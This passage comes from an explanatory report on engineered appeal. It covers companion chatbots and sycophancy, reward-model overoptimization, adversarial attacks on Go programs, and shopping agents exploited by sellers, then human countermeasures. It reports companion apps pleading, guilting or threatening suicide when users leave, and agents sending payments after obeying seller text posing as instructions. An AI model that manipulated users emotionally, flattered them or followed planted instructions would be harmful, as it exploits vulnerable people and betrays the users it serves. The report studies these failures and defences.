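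Appeal and attachment both peaked at a friendliness setting of about 0.5 and were lower at 1. A developer searching for the most engaging setting would therefore end up near the one that creates the most attachment. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was already at 0.28. Raising the setting from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than participants encountered, also raised average scores on sycophancy tests from 37% to 89%.

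The participants resembled the British population, so the trial is good evidence about ordinary adults but much weaker evidence about lonely people who choose an AI companion and talk to it for hours.

### What companion apps do when a user wants to leave

Companion apps sell the relationship itself. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, evaluated five popular apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher opened an account on each app and followed a script from sign-up to cancelling a paid subscription. Other researchers then examined recordings of these sessions and noted every questionable feature.

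The researchers counted 276 dark patterns, designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. For example, Paradot awards relationship points, and Replika shows the user's companion behind the page that sells subscriptions. Another 171 observations concerned anthropomorphism, such as characters that claimed to have emotions or suggested going out for coffee. Erotic or objectifying content was much less evenly spread across the apps, and Linky accounted for 24 of the 32 cases. It sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive.

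The researcher also told each character about plans to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and added that it would miss the user deeply. The characters on Linky and Replika asked why. HiWaifu's character sent a slightly reproachful message and walked away, while Paradot produced only a picture of a character with a blank face.

These were single replies to a new account, set up as a man who wanted to talk to women, so they cannot show how often the apps respond this way. The counts also depend on judgement, since the annotators sometimes disagreed about whether ordinary marketing had become manipulation. Because the evaluation had no real users, it cannot show whether any of these features kept anyone on an app.

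There is some evidence that pleading with users to stay works. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit by De Freitas and his colleagues that found manipulative replies to goodbyes on all five platforms examined. Such replies increased engagement in a general-population sample. De Freitas argues that they exploit the drives for attachment and caregiving, because a user who leaves both gives up a source of comfort and abandons somebody who seems to need care. The caregiving drive also makes a hen run to the distress call of a chick she cannot see.

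For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romances with AI companions as young adults, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. Six had ended the relationship. One woman's companion threatened suicide when she tried to leave. Another participant hesitated to delete the app after an emotional farewell, and a man who wanted to quit went back because his companions' moving faces seemed so alive. A fourth said arguments with her AI boyfriend used up her free messages, so she had to pay to make up with him.

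Chen and Hiniker attribute this behaviour to designs that retain users. That fits the companies' incentives, but chat excerpts cannot establish what caused a reply. Another user had based the companion that threatened suicide on a mentally ill person in a book, so the model may have been playing the part. Models learn from human writing, which contains many jealous and desperate lovers, and could imitate them without anyone tuning the models for retention. The researchers recruited participants through online forums and by contacting people who had posted about their relationships. The participants' accounts show that these things happen, but not how often, or how many people leave without difficulty.

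### Do companions relieve loneliness?

AI companions do relieve loneliness, at least for a while. De Freitas summarizes his own earlier experiments, in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. This seemed to be mainly because people felt heard. The relief returned each day over a week of use but did not accumulate. In another study he cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from killing themselves. These are self-reports, but the benefit would be large if even some of them are right.

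To be supernormal in the strict sense, companions would have to outdo a friend, and in these results they only matched a stranger. In another experiment, texting every day with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. De Freitas objects that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. He calls companions "hyper attachment" objects because they are always available, validate people's feelings and do not seem to judge. His best evidence is that Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. But these users had chosen to keep using the app, and some may have had few close relationships to compare it with.

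Long-term evidence is less encouraging but also weaker. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion platform Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The link between earlier use and later well-being was tiny, since someone one standard deviation above average in intensity at the start could expect only about 0.03 standard deviations lower well-being through continued use.

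The researchers measured current chatbot use, time with others and later well-being in the same follow-up survey, so losing touch with friends might have led people to their chatbots, rather than chatbot use reducing their contact with friends. The 63% of the original sample missing from the follow-up may have included the people most helped or most harmed. A quarter of those who did reply had stopped using Character.AI, which shows that many users can leave.

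Both sets of findings could be right. The research summary in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) suggests that companions can help isolated people in the moment, while heavy and dependent use can displace human contact and increase loneliness. People with little human support gain the most from a companion and are also the most at risk of relying on it.

### What developers have changed

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test models for sycophancy before release and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose between several personalities. Kirk and colleagues' results support the long-term focus, since people warmed to the less friendly models over the month. A choice of personalities may help less, because people would probably choose based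 on first impressions.

Removing a feature can hurt people who have grown attached to it. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users' posts on Reddit became sadder and showed more signs of poor mental health. Users reacted similarly but more mildly when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. De Freitas therefore recommends that developers keep the availability and empathy that comfort people, remove guilt appeals and simulated distress, and avoid abrupt updates. A company could do this without ending users' relationships with their chatbots, though it might lose some of the engagement that those appeals bring.

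### How this differs from food and feeds

A food company sells the same biscuit to millions of people, and a feed selects existing posts for each user. An AI companion can write a new reply to suit one person. It can also adjust its next reply if that person seems bored or hurt, whereas Tinbergen's cardboard heads could not respond when a chick lost interest.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form their preferences partly by interacting with technology, so a system that satisfies those preferences may also be shaping them. Kirk and colleagues found some support for this. Using relationship-seeking models for a month increased people's intention to seek AI companionship, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later.

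In the same trial, participants noticed when the model remembered earlier conversations, but memory did not make it more engaging or likeable, or improve their wellbeing. Among versions without memory, the friendly ones seemed more personalized than the unfriendly ones. For now, a warm manner seems to account for more of a chatbot's appeal than knowledge of the individual user. However, the trial's memory consisted of written summaries, and a model trained on one person's reactions might do better.

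## AI systems as targets of users, sellers and other AI systems

Trained networks also rely on proxies, and some inputs draw stronger responses from them than anything in their training data. Searching for such inputs is much easier than testing dummy eggs on birds, because a copy of a network can process millions of test inputs without tiring or learning from them.

### Images made to excite one unit

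An image-recognition network consists of many simple units, each of which computes a number from the image. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers can build an image that increases its output. They start with random noise, calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the output, and shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it. After hundreds of repetitions, the image often contains fragments such as eyes or fur in arrangements that no photograph shows. It can produce a higher output than any photograph in the training data.

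Nobody can calculate how each pixel affects a living neuron, so neuroscientists use trial and error to find images that strongly activate it. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) evaluated one method for doing this in *XDream*. A generator network turns lists of numbers into images, which researchers show to a monkey while recording from its visual cortex. They keep the lists whose images drew the most activity, mix and slightly alter them to generate the next batch, and repeat the process. Carlos Ponce and colleagues reported experiments of this kind in 2019. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, one such generator can produce a vast range of contours, spots and textures that need not resemble any object, so the search is not limited to familiar things.

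The method finds strong stimuli for monkey neurons, but a monkey can view only a limited number of pictures, and an untested photograph might evoke a stronger response. Xiao and Kreiman therefore ran most of their checks on artificial units used in place of neurons. The images are also hard to interpret. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes neurons that respond strongly to pictures with little in common, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Biologists have the same difficulty interpreting the gull chick's red rod, which may resemble a worm more than a beak.

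### How adversarial images differ

An attacker makes an adversarial image by changing an ordinary picture so slightly that people notice nothing, yet the network gives it the wrong label. The attacker's search has to stay close to the original and only needs to change the label, whereas a search for the image that activates a unit most strongly can alter the picture completely.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a unit adds up 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by either 0.01 or −0.01, and every pixel changes by one brightness level out of 255. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out and the total typically moves by about 4. If an attacker matches the direction of each change to the sign of that pixel's multiplier, the total rises by 1,500. Real networks are more complicated, but the same reasoning roughly applies to small changes. Random camera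 noise is therefore very unlikely to produce an adversarial image, while a deliberate search can find one easily.

### Overoptimizing a reward model

A reward model can be exploited without an attacker, because the developer's own training searches for replies that score highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this affects the quality of the replies in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then used the large model to score the replies that the smaller models favoured.

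In best-of-*n* selection, a language model writes *n* replies and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far selection had moved the replies from the starting model's usual ones by the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n*, using natural logarithms, it is

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence. The average true reward, compared with that of the starting model, followed

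*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b*·*d*)

Here *a* is how fast the true reward rises at first, and *b* is how strongly further selection counteracts the gain. The slope of the curve is *a* − 2*bd*, so the reward peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where the gain is *a*²/(4*b*). At twice that distance, the gain falls to zero. The table illustrates this with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, for which the best number of replies is about 150.

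| Replies to choose from | KL divergence | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0.00 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then did well at predicting results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), which peaks at *d* = *e*^(*a*/*b* − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so developers could optimize against them for longer before the replies got worse. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

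Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, for example, a reward model may keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. They did not expect to see adversarial failure, because their language models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Noise in the scores does not explain the decline either. If the errors followed a bell curve, the best-scoring reply would be less good than it looked, but choosing a higher score would still improve the true reward on average.

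The experiment also left out errors made by human raters, because its true reward came from another network. Raters may prefer the wrong reply, for example when a chatbot flatters them.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found overoptimization also occurs in training methods that learn directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic curve in *d*, the same general shape as the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about equally well. The existence of a peak is therefore more certain than the exact shape of the curve.

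The other question was how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the quality of replies as independent draws from a bell curve. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the largest KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

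Each term is a separate limit. A model that must stay close to its starting point cannot pick out rare, excellent replies. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* replies, so developers cannot use them to identify anything better than the best of those replies. Developers should therefore let *K* grow with the logarithm of *M*. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit by only about 25%.

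Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. The √(log *M*) curve explained 95 to 99% of the variation in the highest true reward reached. It fitted clearly better than curves proportional to *M* or √*M*, but a curve proportional to log *M* fitted almost as well. The experiments are good evidence that extra data brings slowly diminishing returns, and weaker evidence for the precise formula.

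### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs specifically to beat it. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Although they do not play Go well, they win by luring KataGo into serious blunders.

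The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted after adversarial training, in which versions of KataGo were trained against their adversaries to learn to withstand the attacks.

KataGo had learned largely by playing against itself. Its opponent was therefore extremely strong but shared its weaknesses, and training did little to make that opponent steer games towards them. A search aimed at KataGo's mistakes found a weakness that training to play well had missed. KataGo should be one of the easier systems to make robust, because a Go program can practise without limit under fixed rules.

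### Sellers and shopping agents

People sometimes try to talk chatbots out of their safeguards, and developers have not blocked every attempt. Sellers also have a reason to study AI systems, because a growing number of people let AI agents choose products for them.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and tags, and recorded what three AI models bought. The table shows how each change would shift a product's chance of being chosen from a baseline of 10%.

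| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models also favoured products in the top row, but they preferred different columns. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner. With Claude and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved up a row could roughly double its price without losing sales. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly reduced the effect. It also persisted when they received a plain list instead of a web page, so the page's visual layout was not the only cause.

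Allouah and colleagues then asked another AI model to reword one product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Only a quarter of the rewordings had a statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points. Some of that gain is probably luck, since it was the largest of many comparisons. But the seller's model made only one attempt, and a real seller could keep testing new versions. If every seller did so, their gains might partly cancel out.

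In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) offered AI agents two matched products, such as two pairs of headphones, and added a sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The price increase was the sentence's value to the seller. They measured price because a choice rate can't exceed 100%, so it can't show how strong a very effective sentence is.

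| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | No premium |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 22.3% | 7.6% |

The last sentence is the clearest sign of a weakness, because the rival product's description gave the same information in the words "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". A best-seller claim, if true, is some evidence that a product is good. Claude's figures are low partly because it reacts strongly to price. When prices were equal, it still usually preferred the product recommended by experts.

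In a separate test, Buecheler and colleagues measured the value of nine sentences with GPT-4o, then measured the most valuable one again. It was worth 13.3 percentage points more than the average of the nine. Even this small best-of-*n* search would therefore pay a seller well, though the experiment used only five pairs of headphones.

### When sellers have agents too

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft simulation of a market in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. The customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for one of the offers. Some businesses used fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent.

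Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although text posing as instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much more vulnerable, and text posing as instructions often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business.

However, every model favored the first offer it received, accepting it 60 to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Sonnet 4.5, which resisted the false claims best, took the first offer every time in some tests. In such a market, a business could gain more by responding faster than by improving its food or lowering its prices, without deceiving anyone.

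When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents still contacted only a few businesses, and the longer list made it easier to contact the wrong ones.

### Manipulative websites

Dark patterns, which designers created to manipulate people, also work on AI agents. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) collects 700 web tasks with features such as pre-selected extras, false urgency and confusing questions about privacy. For instance, an agent might have to buy flowers on a site that adds expensive delivery unless the buyer removes it. Agents could always avoid the trap and still complete the task.

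The six agents fell for the traps between 59.6% and 78.5% of the time on the 600 tasks the researchers generated, compared with 31% for people. The same agents completed nearly every task when the traps were removed. Obstacles that made the user's preferred choice harder, and false signs of popularity, worked best on the agents. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) reports lower rates but a similar ranking, with obstruction succeeding 52.2% of the time and social engineering 47.9%.

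Longer reasoning sometimes made agents more vulnerable. Cuvin and colleagues describe a Gemini agent that had to buy the best air fryer and saw a pop-up urging it to "SECURE IT NOW!" With a short reasoning limit, the agent dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought another model. With a much longer limit, it also closed the pop-up but later treated the message as a possible sign of quality and bought the advertised fryer. Across all the generated tasks, the traps' success rate against this model rose from 37.6% to 71.2% when the limit was raised from 256 to 16,384 tokens (pieces of text). More reasoning had no such effect on OpenAI's o3.

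Part of this increase may have a less worrying explanation. An agent that gets lost early never reaches a trap at the checkout. Gemini completed more tasks when it could reason for longer, so it probably also encountered more traps.

### Text written for AI search

A search assistant reads many web pages and combines them into one answer. Companies that want to appear in that answer have begun writing pages so that AI systems will select and quote them, a practice called generative engine optimization. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) lists studies in which this practice made a page more visible in the answers or a product more likely to be recommended. AI systems also choose software tools partly by their descriptions, and in one study, better descriptions changed which of five equivalent tools a model selected.

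Some of this text gives clearer information, which also helps the user. But Buecheler and colleagues also cite experiments in which specially written pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competitors. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended all of those sellers' products less often. Each seller still had a reason to continue, because stopping alone would give its rivals the advantage.

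### Do newer models resist better?

Newer models are better at resisting some kinds of manipulation, especially crude ones, but the improvement is uneven.

| Test | Older or smaller model | Newer or larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooking a slightly cheaper but otherwise identical product | GPT-4o: about 25% | GPT-4.1: about 9% |
| False claims and text posing as instructions | GPT-4o: vulnerable | Claude Sonnet 4.5: almost immune |
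| Accepting the first offer | GPT-4o: up to 100% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: up to 100% |
| Manipulative websites | GPT-4o: 78.5% | GPT-5: 70.8% |
| Manipulative websites, two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion parameters: 38.5% | 72 billion parameters: 73.7% |

One plausible reason is that fake credentials and planted instructions look suspicious, and developers know to train against them. But taking the first acceptable offer looks like ordinary, efficient behaviour unless somebody compares it with later offers. Most of these results concern models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better or have different weaknesses.

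### Defending AI systems

Adversarial training works best against attacks that resemble the examples used in training. The Go result shows that an attacker may still find another way to exploit the same weakness. For reward models, a similar defence is to collect fresh human ratings of the latest model's replies and train a new reward model on them. If a developer covers the same total distance *d* in *k* rounds, the formula of Gao and colleagues for reinforcement learning predicts an extra true reward of

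*b*·*d*·log *k*

Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. This assumes that each new reward model is as reliable as the last. New ratings won't help if the raters keep making the same mistake. Aouad and colleagues also cite work on combining several reward models, which reduces overoptimization but does not eliminate it.

Developers can also patch a weakness soon after somebody discovers it. According to Allouah and colleagues, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the model's preference from the bottom row to the top row. A seller who had paid for a place in the bottom row would have lost the benefit immediately, but sellers could exploit the new bias just as easily. Frequent updates are most useful if they come faster than attackers can find the next weakness.

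Cuvin and colleagues tested a separate model that examined each web page and warned an AI agent about suspicious elements. The warnings reduced the success of dark patterns by an average of 28.6%, compared with 12% for general advice about dark patterns in the agent's instructions. They helped most with false urgency and false popularity, and less with misleading wording. Some agents detected a trick but still failed to avoid it. One correctly identified a double negative in a question about sharing personal data, then reasoned its way to the wrong answer.

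Limits on repeated queries slow the attacker's search. Suppose an agent chooses a product 10% of the time, and a seller wants to know whether a new description raises this to 15%. A reliable test needs about 700 queries for each of the two descriptions, which would take two weeks at a limit of 100 queries a day. If the new description raised the rate to 30%, about 60 queries for each would be enough, and the test would take little more than a day. Limits therefore hinder small refinements much more than the discovery of serious weaknesses. Sellers could also get around the limits by opening several accounts, or by experimenting on a similar model they run themselves and hoping that the result transfers, as the attack on KataGo did.

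A marketplace can remove some weaknesses without changing the model. It could hold every offer until a deadline and then show them together in random order. Agents might still favour the offer listed first, but no business could secure that place by replying faster.

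## What people and governments have done, and what it changed

People cannot retrain their appetites as easily as a developer can retrain a shopping agent after a seller finds a weakness in it. But they can get bored, keep a product out of reach or take a drug that reduces their cravings, and their governments can restrict what companies sell and to whom.

### Boredom, willpower and app limits

People habituate to stimuli without any effort. In 1994 AT&T bought one of the first banner advertisements on the web, and reportedly 44% of the people who saw it clicked. Today a 1% click rate is good for a banner. Participants in the month-long chatbot trial likewise tired of the friendlier versions. But habituation is weak protection against a feed or a video site, because people get used to particular stimuli, and a company that can produce new ones cheaply can keep replacing those its users have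 stopped noticing.

Abstinence works for people who manage it, but a 2004 review by John Hughes and colleagues found that only 3 to 5% of smokers who tried to quit without help were still abstinent 6 to 12 months later. Other habits may be easier to interrupt. David Fernandez and colleagues randomly assigned 176 students who regularly used pornography either to give it up for a week or to carry on, and those who gave it up reported no more withdrawal symptoms than the others. But a week is short, and the minority who cannot control their viewing might find abstaining much harder.

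Software can help people who want to use their phones less. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American Android users. Those who could set daily limits for their apps spent 22 minutes a day less on social media, browsers and YouTube over 12 weeks, a fall of 16%. Participants who were paid to use these apps less for 20 days cut their use by 56 minutes a day during that period, and were still using them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks afterwards.

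These people had volunteered for a study of phone use, and voluntary tools don't help people who never turn them on. During a federal trial against Meta in August 2026, lawyers for several states questioned Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudges teenagers to close the app. The lawyers accused him of promoting it publicly even though very few teenagers used it, according to WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

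### Appetite drugs

Semaglutide, sold as Wegovy and Ozempic, imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal that reduces appetite. In a 2021 trial led by John Wilding, 1,961 overweight or obese adults received weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for 68 weeks, along with advice on diet and exercise. The semaglutide group lost an average of 14.9% of their body weight, and the placebo group lost 2.4%. No food tax or warning label has had nearly as large an effect.

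Semaglutide changes the eater's response instead of the food, so it can work whatever recipes manufacturers develop. John Blundell and colleagues found that 30 people with obesity ate 24% fewer calories and had fewer cravings after 12 weeks on the drug than after 12 weeks on a placebo. Sylvia Hristakeva and colleagues found that American households spent about 5% less on groceries, and about 10% less on savoury snacks, within six months of a member starting semaglutide or a similar drug.

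The protection lasts only during treatment. A year after Wilding's participants stopped taking semaglutide, they had regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

Drugs like semaglutide might also weaken the desire for things other than food. In a small trial led by Christian Hendershot, 48 people with alcohol use disorder took low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide craved alcohol less and drank less on the days they drank, but they did not drink on fewer days. Large trials have yet to show whether the drugs help people who gamble or scroll compulsively.

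### Families, congregations and schools

A shared rule can protect people who would find it hard to resist temptation alone. Seventh-day Adventists, members of a Protestant church, mostly avoid tobacco and alcohol, and many are vegetarian. Gary Fraser and David Shavlik calculated in 2001 that a 30-year-old Adventist man in California could expect to live 7.3 years longer than other white Californian men, and an Adventist woman 4.4 years longer than other white women. Much of this difference probably comes from not smoking, and people who are willing to follow strict rules may be healthier in other ways. Shared rules can also do harm, since some people who feel addicted to pornography are distressed mainly because they disapprove of it.

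A teenager who gives up social media alone may lose touch with friends. School phone bans address this problem by having students put their phones away together. Bans also seem to improve learning slightly in some places. Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy studied 91 English schools and found that test scores rose by about 6% of a standard deviation after a ban, with most of the gain among low achievers. A similar Swedish study found no effect. The largest randomized trial included nearly 17,000 Indian college students. Alp Sungu and colleagues had some classes hand in their phones, which raised grades by about 9% of a standard deviation.

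Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared the phone use and mental well-being of 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools with either strict or permissive phone rules. Pupils at strict schools used their phones about 40 minutes less during the school day, but their total use was not detectably lower and their well-being was no better. They seem to have made up much of the lost time at home. The schools had chosen their own rules, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

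### Taxes and warning labels on food

A tax on sugary drinks can work by raising prices or by giving manufacturers a reason to use less sugar. In 2014 Mexico introduced a tax of one peso a litre on drinks with added sugar. The rate was the same however much sugar was added, so a manufacturer that halved the sugar in its drink would still have paid the same tax. Arantxa Colchero and colleagues estimated that purchases of taxed drinks fell by 5.5% in the first year and 9.7% in the second.

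Britain's 2018 soft drinks levy depends on how much sugar a drink contains. It originally charged manufacturers 18 pence a litre for drinks with at least 5 but less than 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and 24 pence for those with 8 grams or more. Companies changed their recipes even before it took effect, so even people who never thought about the tax got less sugar. Peter Scarborough and colleagues found that the share of drinks above the lower threshold fell from 49% in 2015 to 15% in early 2019. A year after the levy began, households were buying about 10% less sugar in soft drinks than expected from earlier trends, although they were buying slightly more soft drink.

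Shoppers can avoid a local tax by driving to stores outside the area it covers. In Philadelphia, sales of taxed drinks fell by 51% in the first year of the tax, but higher sales just outside the city offset about a quarter of that decline.

In 2016, Chile made companies put black octagonal warnings on packaged food and drink high in calories, sugar, salt or saturated fat, and banned advertising these products to children or selling them in schools. Lindsey Smith Taillie and colleagues estimated that households bought 24% fewer calories from these products than they would have without the measures. But households also bought more food without warnings, so total calories from packaged food and drink fell by only 3.5%.

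Some American states have tried to stop people from buying sweets and soda with food aid. In June 2026 a judge ruled that the federal government could not block these purchases, overturning current or planned restrictions in 23 states (ABC7 San Francisco, *Judge rules government can't stop SNAP dollars from buying candy*, 2026).

### Limits on hours and ages

From 2011, South Korea barred children under 16 from playing online games between midnight and 6 a.m. Changjun Lee and colleagues estimated that this gave teenagers about one and a half minutes more sleep a night. The government abolished the rule a decade after introducing it. China set stricter limits, allowing minors 90 minutes of online games on most days from 2019 and, from 2021, one hour a day only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

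Evidence conflicts on whether China's limits on minors' gaming reduced play. David Zendle and colleagues analysed more than 7 billion hours of play and found no sign that heavy gaming became less common after the 2019 rule. But they could not separate children from adults in their data, which came from games built with one company's software. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors' share of play on its Chinese games fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% in September 2021, after the stricter rule began. Tencent has an interest in appearing to comply, and its figures count a child who borrows a grandparent's account as an adult.

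Age checks for pornography have so far diverted visitors as well as deterring them. David Lang and colleagues studied web searches in American states that introduced these checks. Searches for Pornhub, which blocked all users in most of those states, fell by 51%. Searches for a large rival that ignored the laws rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%. The researchers could not tell how old the searchers were, so the laws may still have stopped some children from coming across pornography by accident. The US Supreme Court upheld Texas's law in 2025.

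### Australia's first year

On 10 December 2025, Australia became the first country to ban children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The companies must take reasonable steps to exclude them, but children and their parents face no penalty. Within days, companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is following more than 4,000 families for two years and has published results for the first three months. Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?* (2026) and Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban* give the following figures.

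| | Before the ban | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using social media at all | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Daily use of messaging apps | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The share of children with accounts fell by 10.3 percentage points, but use fell by only 4.4 points. This suggests that more than half of the children who lost their accounts kept watching without one or used someone else's. The survey didn't include similar children who weren't under a ban, so other changes could explain part of either drop.

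Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia found even less change among 408 adolescents. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. Daily use fell only slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and did not fall among younger children. Between 15% and 19% used a fake account and up to 11% used private browsing to get around the restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

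Children also moved to services outside the ban. They spent more time on messaging and gaming, and nearly 22% were on Pinterest. Their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly (Holt, 2026, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*). Whether this shift is bad depends on what those services do. A private group chat has no ranking formula that rewards outrage, but parents cannot easily see what happens in it.

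The results are a better test of enforcement than of the age limit itself. Half of the under-16s who still had accounts told the regulator that no platform had asked them to confirm their age, according to CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*. In September 2026 Parliament gave the regulator stronger powers to demand documents and raised the maximum penalty to A$99 million, according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push* (2026). Opponents have challenged the ban in Australia's High Court, arguing that it violates the right to political communication. Supporters expect the ban to most benefit children who are still too young for social media and may never start, but a three-month survey cannot measure that benefit.

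### Suing over design

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury reached the first verdict in the many American lawsuits brought by young people who say social media companies got them addicted. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M., said she became addicted as a child and that this worsened her mental health. The jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

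Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 usually protects American companies from such claims, because it shields them from liability for what other people post. If a teenager sues Instagram for showing her harmful photographs, for example, her complaint is about other people's posts. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore concentrated on infinite scroll and autoplay, as the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* explains. The companies built those features themselves, and the features keep people watching whatever the posts contain. The lawyers could therefore treat the app as a badly designed product, like a car with faulty brakes.

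Design cannot be completely separated from content. Infinite scroll would not hold users' attention if the posts were dull, and the companies' lawyers objected repeatedly during the five-week trial that questions were straying into content. Ranking is even harder to separate from content, because choosing which posts to show is close to what a publisher does. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not automatically block claims about how a company designs its own product, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026). Other courts may disagree. Meta and YouTube have appealed the K.G.M. verdict after the trial judge refused to overturn it.

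No second jury in Los Angeles has considered the argument. The next plaintiffs chosen for trial either settled or withdrew their claims, and the last remaining defendant, Snap, settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that a settlement keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. A settlement also keeps that evidence from researchers who want to know what companies tested.

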